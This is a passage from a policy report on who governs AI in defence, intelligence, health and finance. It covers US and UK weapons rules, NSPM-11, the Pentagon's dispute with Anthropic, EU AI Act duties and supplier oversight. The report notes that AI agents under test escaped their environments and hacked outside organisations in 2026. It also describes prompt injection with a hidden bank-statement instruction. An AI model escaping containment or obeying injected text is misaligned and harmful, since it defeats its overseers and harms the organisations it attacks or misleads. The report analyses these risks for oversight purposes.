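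The directive also requires tests after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work as well as before. If the update affects how the munition moves between states, such as from searching to attacking, the whole system may need operational testing again. Automation can speed up testing, but if the enemy changes its camouflage every week and full testing takes a month, the Army has to choose between an outdated munition and one it has only partly tested. The directive gives commanders no method for choosing.

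#### Gaps in the manual

The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The test office plans to update it when procedures for these types of AI mature. The American guidance on bank models left out generative AI for a similar reason. If the munition used reinforcement learning to coordinate with others in a swarm, the directive's general testing duties would still apply, but the manual would provide no procedures for meeting them.

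The test office may also have less capacity for this work. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang. Testing a conventional missile already takes specialists and test ranges, and the manual adds independent datasets, AI experts and studies of operators for AI systems.

### Legal reviews and the British rules

Lawyers also have to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, but the directive requires US legal reviews, including when the military modifies a weapon.

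For the munition, lawyers would ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. The last question is the hardest to answer for an AI weapon. Lawyers can judge an artillery shell by measurements of its accuracy and blast. Whether the munition can distinguish a tank from a tractor depends on its software and surroundings, so lawyers need the test results and enough technical knowledge to interpret them. They might conclude that it would be lawful to use in open desert but not in a city, and commanders would then have to observe that limit.

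Article 36 doesn't specify who must carry out the review, what evidence they need or whether the state must publish the result. It also doesn't state when a software update turns an existing weapon into a new one. A lawful weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack, so the review doesn't replace a commander's duty to consider each attack.

The UK's Ministry of Defence has separate rules for AI in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), issued in November 2024. They apply to military AI in general, including weapons and software that plans supply convoys. Project teams must assess ethical, legal and safety risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest projects need approval at a higher level. Its standard for human involvement is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Wider British policy calls for "meaningful human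 control" through human involvement that suits the context.

The British term "oversight" arguably suggests that someone should keep watching after launch, while an American commander could exercise "judgment" entirely beforehand. But the British wording also depends on context, and neither country has defined a minimum level of human involvement. JSP 936 is an internal policy too, so the Ministry of Defence writes the rules, runs the projects and checks those projects itself.

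### The overdue revision of the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new version by early December, but it has continued to expand its use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems should start work by 1 October 2027.

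The Pentagon may have finished a revision and kept it internal, but the 2023 text is still the latest version outsiders can read. They can't yet tell whether the Pentagon will keep the senior reviews.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, fears that a hurried revision could weaken testing. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks of any change that shortened tests or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He warned that faulty weapons could hit American or allied troops, and that an enemy might cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon fielded too quickly.

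Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Troops have a strong reason to reject a weapon that might attack them, but they had the same reason before 2003, when the military left Patriot's known identification problem unfixed. That incentive is weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians, who have no say in what the Army buys.

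### Targeting software outside the weapons rules

Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or any system that isn't a weapon. Some of these exclusions make sense, since unguided munitions don't select targets, but others are harder to justify. For example, a cyber tool could spread through an enemy's network and select which computers to disable without needing senior review under the directive.

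The exclusions also cover much of the software that influences which people and buildings the military attacks. Suppose the Army puts the munition's image-recognition software in an unarmed surveillance drone. The drone labels a vehicle as a tank and sends its position to an officer, who orders an artillery strike. A labeling error could be as deadly as in the munition, but the three officials don't have to review the drone's software. The officer is supposed to catch the error, but people tend to accept automated recommendations, as the trials with doctors found.

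Intelligence software can influence a decision to strike even earlier. A program might search phone records and list suspected fighters, which analysts use to decide whom a drone should follow. By the time an officer considers a strike, the suspicion may look like an established fact, and the officer may not know that it came from a program.

General-purpose language models now do some of this work. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had worked around the clock to check these targets, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. That might be enough time to confirm a known missile site, but not to find out who has recently moved into a building.

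In the early days of the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not establish that a language model selected the school, and people using an outdated map can make the same mistake. But testing only the weapon would not have revealed the problem, because a missile can work correctly and still hit a building that someone wrongly listed as a target.

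CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Reviewers could then examine the databases, the software, the officers' workload and the missile together. It would be hard to decide where the chain begins, since a map, a weather forecast and a translation program can all contribute to a strike. One workable limit might be to include any software that names, ranks or locates targets. In the case of the school, a reviewer could have asked how old the entries in the target database were, and whether officers could see this before approving a strike.

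## Who can enforce limits on AI in defence and intelligence?

The executive branch enforces most of the limits on its own defence and intelligence AI. Congress can demand reports and cut budgets. Civilian regulators have almost no role, and courts rarely help the people these systems harm. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to keep two limits in its contract with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon barred its products from defence work.

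### Why the usual enforcers are weak

Suppose an intelligence agency's software lists a taxi driver as a suspected fighter because one of his regular passengers is a fighter, and a drone strike kills him. His family will probably never learn that a program picked him out, because the agency keeps both the software and the list secret.

No AI regulator would investigate a breach of limits on AI in defence or intelligence. The EU AI Act excludes national security, and the White House budget office's 2025 rules on how federal agencies use AI don't cover national security systems.

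The family could try to sue, but American courts have turned away similar claims. In 1988, a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the relatives' claims because Congress has kept the government immune from suits over combat in wartime. The court also dismissed their claims against companies that built the ship's Aegis air-defence system.

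Secrecy also makes surveillance hard to challenge in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, by contrast, hears complaints from people who cannot prove that an intelligence service watched them, though the tribunal can examine evidence they never see.

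Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine secret programs, but they can only report what they find. The president can also remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025.

Most of the detailed limits are therefore policies, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The executive branch writes these policies and can waive or replace them.

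### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, now sets the overall policy for AI in defence and intelligence. Two of its four "pillars", adoption and adaptation, are about getting commercial AI into use quickly. The other two are assurance and accountability.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, "without failure, under given conditions". The memorandum doesn't set a maximum failure rate, which a tester would need.

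The pillar is more specific about suppliers, requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, degrade or disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, since an army can't rely on software that its maker could switch off during a battle. But the requirement is meant to protect the military from its suppliers, and it doesn't protect the taxi driver.

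The memorandum's accountability pillar bans the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The surveillance ban adds little to existing law. If the law lets an agency buy the location records of 200,000 phones from a data broker, the memorandum doesn't stop it from using a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships.

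The memorandum's only explicit sanction applies to suppliers. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with the policy. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. There is no stated penalty for an agency that breaks the policy. Under its last section, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

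#### What the 2024 rules had prohibited

NSPM-11 repealed President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, and the guidance issued under it. The most important piece of guidance was the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which contained a list of prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
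- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- take humans out of decisions that are critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons.

For other "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time for military action, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. They also had to monitor it in use and keep an annual inventory. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

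Some of the prohibited uses remain illegal despite the repeal. The Constitution still protects people from some kinds of profiling, for example, and the Pentagon has its own rules on strikes. But officials can no longer consult the list to find out whether AI may estimate civilian casualties. The 2024 framework was also an executive policy, which outsiders could not enforce, and it lasted about 19 months.

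#### Deadlines that outsiders can't check

NSPM-11 gave agencies either 90 or 120 days to write most of the replacement rules.

| Document | Deadline | Does the memorandum require publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | 3 September 2026 | No |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | No |
| Classified annex on sensitive issues | 3 September 2026 | No |
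| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | 3 October 2026 | Yes, after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October 2026 | Only "where appropriate", after White House review |

The Pentagon either missed the first deadline or met it without publishing the result. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies met the other deadlines, because the annex is meant to be secret and agencies could have delivered the test methods to the White House on time without anyone else seeing them. Outsiders currently know more about the repealed 2024 framework, which was public, than about the rules that replaced it.

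#### Supporters and critics

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give troops and intelligence officers the most advanced AI while ensuring responsible use. Some advocates of AI regulation also welcomed it. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* highlights the updated policies and the plans to hire technical staff.

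The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was much more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed.

Two former officials assess the memorandum, NSPM-11, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 weapons directive, sees more continuity than change, because both the Biden and Trump administrations made human commanders accountable for AI. He doubts that people will trust the Trump White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible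 AI officer, notes that the Biden administration sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, while under NSPM-11 the security agencies build their own testing methods and test range.

Horowitz is right about the general principle of accountability. But officials could see from the 2024 list which uses were off limits, while the public text of NSPM-11 has only much vaguer bans on censorship, bias and unlawful surveillance. Security agencies that test systems in-house can use secret data and realistic missions, which a civilian body might not have access to. But they also want to use the systems they are testing, so a bad result is inconvenient for them.

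### What Congress has made binding

Congress has more power over the Pentagon than any other outside body, because it controls the Pentagon's budget and can impose duties on it by law. It passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, and the act for fiscal 2026 has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) examines the main ones.

#### Assessing models (section 1533)

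Under section 1533, a Pentagon team has until 1 June 2027 to develop a standard method for assessing AI models. The method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028, two years after the act became law. AI companies release new models many times a year, so the Pentagon may replace some systems before assessing them.

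A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. An assistant that helps 100,000 employees write emails would qualify, but a program that ranks targets for 40 analysts wouldn't, even if it influenced 1,000 decisions about strikes a day. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The threshold would make more sense if it were based on the number of people a system could harm.

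The act sets no minimum score either. Apparently, as long as the Pentagon completed the assessment on time, it could give a system a poor score and keep using it.

#### Reporting waivers (section 1061)

If the Pentagon waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon, section 1061 requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days. The notice must identify the weapon, explain why the Pentagon granted the waiver and state how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex. The duty is clear and the committees can check that the Pentagon has met it, although troops might have used the weapon for a month before the committees hear of it.

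Earlier acts require the Pentagon to report annually until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to brief the committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon has revised the directive without announcing it, the committees should therefore know.

#### Security rules for contractors (section 1513)

Section 1513 is the provision most likely to bind private companies. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI that deals with risks such as disloyal employees, poisoned training data and tampering by an enemy. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing regulations "or take other similar action" to apply the framework to contractors. A company that trains a target-recognition model might have to restrict who can edit the training images and log every change, and it could lose the contract if it broke these terms.

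The Pentagon has to weigh better security against slower AI development when it writes these rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has already indicated that he favors speed, writing in a January 2026 strategy memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

If the Pentagon ignores any of these three sections, Congress can hold hearings, block nominees or withhold money. Members of the public generally can't sue over a missing report, so enforcement depends on whether enough legislators care. Even basic facts can be hard to find. The act also required a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, but as of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public information on whether it existed. Bills for the 2027 act contain more AI provisions.

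### Cuts to the testing office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than the officials buying a weapon would judge how it performed. The director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. By law, a major weapon generally can't go into full production until it has been through operational testing, and the director must report on the results.

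In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and to give up its contractors. He said that an internal review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work does overlap, because the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own testers. But those testers belong to the service that wants the weapon, and Congress set up the office because of that conflict of interest.

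The order came five months after the office's manual on testing AI took effect. The manual added to the work of testing, and the office now has about half as many people to oversee it. Hegseth could not abolish the office without Congress, but he could weaken it by cutting its staff. A director with too few staff may still sign every report the law requires, but rely more on what the services and contractors provide.

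The Pentagon also has few other specialist staff, and by February 2026 it had filled only three of ten authorised posts for responsible AI. GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council had no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

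American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next.

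In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws.

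#### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. It said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. That would be impractical for an officer with only ten minutes to act.

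The Pentagon also said it could not trust future versions of Claude. Anthropic could train the next version to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers lawful. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials took this as a warning that the company might interfere.

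Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. He said Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about, and offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

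Anthropic also said it could not interfere with a model in use, and the court found this undisputed. Once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Each new version goes through security tests and independent evaluations before the Pentagon approves it. Anthropic argued that the real reason for the designations was its public criticism of the government's views on military AI.

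#### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two laws, two courts heard the dispute.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
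| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it was because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's actions undermined its claim that it feared sabotage. The Pentagon had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. The day after the formal designation, a senior official emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

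The appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that they didn't matter under the 2018 law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon needs new versions of its models and cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also describes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

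The majority had a point about new versions, because tests can miss rare behaviour. If a new model refused one task in 1,000, a 300-task test would miss this about 74% of the time. But the same is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. Every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so if that can count as manipulation, the Pentagon could apply the label to almost any AI company.

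On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the broader bans remain blocked. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

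### Can a supplier's contract be a safeguard?

The Pentagon was clearly responsible for complying with Anthropic's limits, but the limits lacked most of what makes a requirement enforceable. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only from a leak, a news report or a contractor. It could then have ended the agreement or refused to supply the next version, but either step would have supported the Pentagon's complaint that its supplier was unreliable.

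Anthropic's limits were also narrow. A ban on autonomous warfare probably doesn't apply if Claude ranks 1,000 targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, because a person has made every decision. And the Pentagon could buy from another vendor. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the talks collapsed.

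NSPM-11 has probably made such terms harder to negotiate. It is aimed at companies with the "capability" to prevent the use of a system, which Anthropic said it did not have. But an official could also read it as covering a company that repeatedly insists on contractual limits, and few companies will want to take that risk.

Whether a supplier *should* set limits depends on the reason for them. A company that has tested its model for years knows a lot about how the model fails. When it warns that the model isn't reliable enough to choose targets, it is doing much the same as a medical device maker that warns its software hasn't been tested on children. The Pentagon can answer that kind of limit by testing the model for the task and showing the results to an independent reviewer.

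The limit on surveillance is harder to justify on those grounds. Anthropic gave one technical reason, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it worried mainly about what a government could do with a model that worked well. That is a question about the powers of the state, and voters didn't choose Anthropic to answer it. The company could also change its mind, as it did about most of its other restrictions, and a rival might set a different limit. Nguyen argues that Congress should decide. Unlike a contract, a statute would cover every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't escape it by switching to another model.

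Until Congress acts, a contract may be the only limit on a use that the law allows but the supplier considers dangerous. A company is entitled to refuse that work, and a refusal at least makes the public aware that the use is disputed. But such a limit does much less to protect the people under surveillance, because they can't enforce it.

### The United Nations decision

International rules could in theory bind governments that don't set their own limits. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, states at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

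The conference left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Either could block a treaty that every other government wants, because the talks are held under a convention that works by consensus. Countries that favour a ban could negotiate one outside the convention, as was done for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia have joined neither of those treaties.

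## Who answers for a general-purpose model used in all three sectors?

The organisation that uses a general-purpose model, or the company that built a product on it, usually answers for it, even though the model's maker holds much of the evidence they would need to do so. EU law now gives the maker some duties too, but the strictest of these concern very large-scale risks, not mistakes in a particular hospital or bank.

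Suppose a hospital uses a company's language model to summarise family doctors' referral letters to specialists. A bank uses the same model to summarise documents submitted with loan applications, and a military command uses it to summarise intelligence reports on buildings the command may attack. The maker sells the model as a general assistant and updates it several times a year. The maker's instructions don't mention referral letters, loans or targets.

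### Checks that depend on the maker

Rules based on intended use work badly for a general-purpose model whose maker hasn't declared a use in any of the three sectors. Under the EU AI Act, responsibility moves to the organisation that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. That organisation counts as the provider of the resulting system and will have to meet the high-risk duties once they apply. If a bank starts using the model to judge whether people can repay a loan, it will have to give the authorities technical documents about a model whose training data it has never seen.

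Independent validation is also harder. The bank's validators can give the model documents and check the summaries, but they can't inspect the training data or the maker's unpublished test results, so even a good score is hard to interpret. If the hospital tests the model on published case reports, the model may have learned from those same reports, and only the maker can find out. The hospital can mostly avoid this problem by testing on its own letters, which have never been online. American banks get little help from their regulators' April 2026 guidance on models, which excludes generative AI.

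Change control normally starts when an organisation decides to alter its own system. With a general-purpose model, the maker decides when to alter it, and a hospital using the model may not know that anything has changed.

### How a silent update invalidates a test

Suppose the hospital tests the model on 300 letters that each mention a warning sign of cancer, such as unexplained weight loss. Every summary includes the sign, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the model leaves it out less than about 1% of the time. Specialists start using the summaries to decide how soon to see each patient.

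Three months later, the maker trains the model to give shorter answers, because most customers prefer them. The maker's own tests show an improvement, but the new version leaves out the warning sign in 4% of letters. If the hospital receives 50 such letters a week, about two patients each week may wait too long. The hospital's test result is still accurate for the old version, which it no longer uses. The same update could also make the model omit a borrower's explanation for a missed payment, or the date of a report that a building was empty.

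The hospital could guard against this by repeating its tests. If a clinician takes three minutes to check one summary, checking all 300 letters would take 15 hours and almost certainly reveal the problem. A nightly check of 20 letters takes one hour, but has only a 56% chance of including a letter that the new version gets wrong. If none of the 20 is affected, checking the same ones the next night probably won't help, so the hospital should check different letters each night.

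Real updates have had similar effects. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The code wasn't necessarily worse, but the change would have caused a problem for any customer whose software ran the code automatically.

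Makers often let business customers stay on a dated version of a model for a while. This helps, but the maker eventually retires it. If the maker gives 60 days' notice and a hospital needs 90 days to test the replacement with its specialists, the hospital must spend a month with an untested model or none. The maker may also change the safety filters or standing instructions around a dated version, which can change the answers even though the model is the same.

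The Pentagon has more control than most hospitals or banks because it decides when a new version of Claude goes onto its systems. A hospital could get similar control by running an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the trained model, on its own computers, but it would then have to deal with security problems itself. It might also know less about how the maker built the model, because the AI Act exempts the makers of many open models from some documentation duties.

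#### Blame after an accident

Suppose a patient's cancer goes untreated for four months because the summary left out her weight loss. The hospital bought the summary tool from a software vendor, which built it on the model. The hospital can blame the vendor for selling an unreliable tool, and the vendor can blame the maker for changing the model. The maker can reply that it never offered the model for this purpose and that its terms make customers responsible for checking the output.

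An investigator would want to run the letter through the old and new versions to see whether the update caused the omission. This may be impossible if the maker has retired the old version. The hospital therefore needs to record which version wrote each summary, and the vendor has to give the hospital that information.

### What EU law requires of the maker

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required every maker of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Most makers must also prepare technical documents for the AI Office and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.

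The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The makers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

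The duty to inform companies that build on the model is the most useful one for the hospital. The information must cover the tasks the model suits, the uses its maker accepts, and the type and origin of the training data. The maker owes it to whoever builds an AI system on the model, so a hospital that buys a finished product has to rely on its vendor to pass it on. The Act requires makers to keep the information up to date but doesn't set a notice period for updates.

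The systemic-risk duties help the hospital less when a model misses a sign of cancer. A voluntary code of practice, which many leading makers have signed to show that they comply, singles out four other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The code is more precise about who inside the company must answer for systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a maker must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The maker must also describe in its safety framework how it has assigned them, so if a dangerous model gets out, the AI Office can find out whose job it was to prevent that. The hospital has no equivalent right to learn who approved the update that shortened its summaries.

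#### The first enforcement test

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. These incidents are strong evidence that developers' own controls can fail.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but officials considered them insufficient and sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how customers use the models. Judging by that description, they don't cover notice of updates.

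The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open one in December or January. It would first have to decide whether the Act covers the incidents, since the law exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption protects the companies, the AI Office will have much less power over a model before it goes on sale, when the maker runs some of its riskiest tests.

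### What makers disclose by choice

Most leading makers publish a system card with each major model. This report covers tests the maker ran before release, for example of how much the model could help an attacker and how often it deceives users. Some makers also let government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute, test their models.

A system card is more useful for ruling a model out than for showing that it suits a particular job. A hospital can reject a model if the card reports that it invents facts in 5% of long summaries, but even if the figure is 0.5%, the hospital still doesn't know the rate for referral letters. High scores on medical questions don't show that a model is suitable either. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, models that did well on their own were of little help to the people who used them.

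Some results carry over more easily. Many system cards cover prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document acts as new instructions to the model. A loan applicant could hide a line in a bank statement telling the model to describe their income as stable, so the bank should pay attention to these results. The military command may benefit most from tests by government institutes, which focus on cyberattacks and other security threats. But no institute is likely to test whether the model keeps the dates when it summarises reports on buildings. A maker may also release a minor update without a new card.

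In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral voluntarily promised shutdown mechanisms by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety. The French safety group CeSIA objects that the pledge lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Even if the companies keep their promise, shutting down a dangerous model would also cut off the hospital's summaries. The hospital therefore needs enough staff to read the letters, or a second model it has already tested.

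### Dependence on a few suppliers

Financial regulators have done the most to address this kind of dependence. A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of UK financial firms' high-materiality systems, broadly those that matter most to the firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In the two authorities' 2024 survey, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named.

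A bank may not realise how much it depends on a single model. It could buy a fraud checker, a call-centre assistant and a coding tool from three vendors that all use the same one. If the maker withdrew that model, the bank would lose all three tools on the same day.

#### DORA in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. The authorities start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

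One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier obstructs it, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily turnover for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €50 billion, the maximum total would be about €250 million. The overseer can't fine a supplier for ignoring a recommendation, but as a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using that supplier.

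In November 2025, the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no dedicated AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. They also said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime.

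Designation may not give regulators as much control as they want. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some suppliers' EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over the cloud providers could still be limited. The same problem could arise with an American AI developer that trains and updates its models in California.

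#### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury designates critical third parties, usually on the regulators' advice. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make binding rules for these suppliers, a power that goes further than the recommendations under DORA. According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, suppliers must manage risks to the services they provide and communicate openly with regulators and client firms, particularly during major incidents.

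The UK Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as critical third parties in July 2026. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer. The Treasury Committee had wanted major AI and cloud suppliers designated before the end of 2026 (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). The government has so far met only the cloud part of that request.

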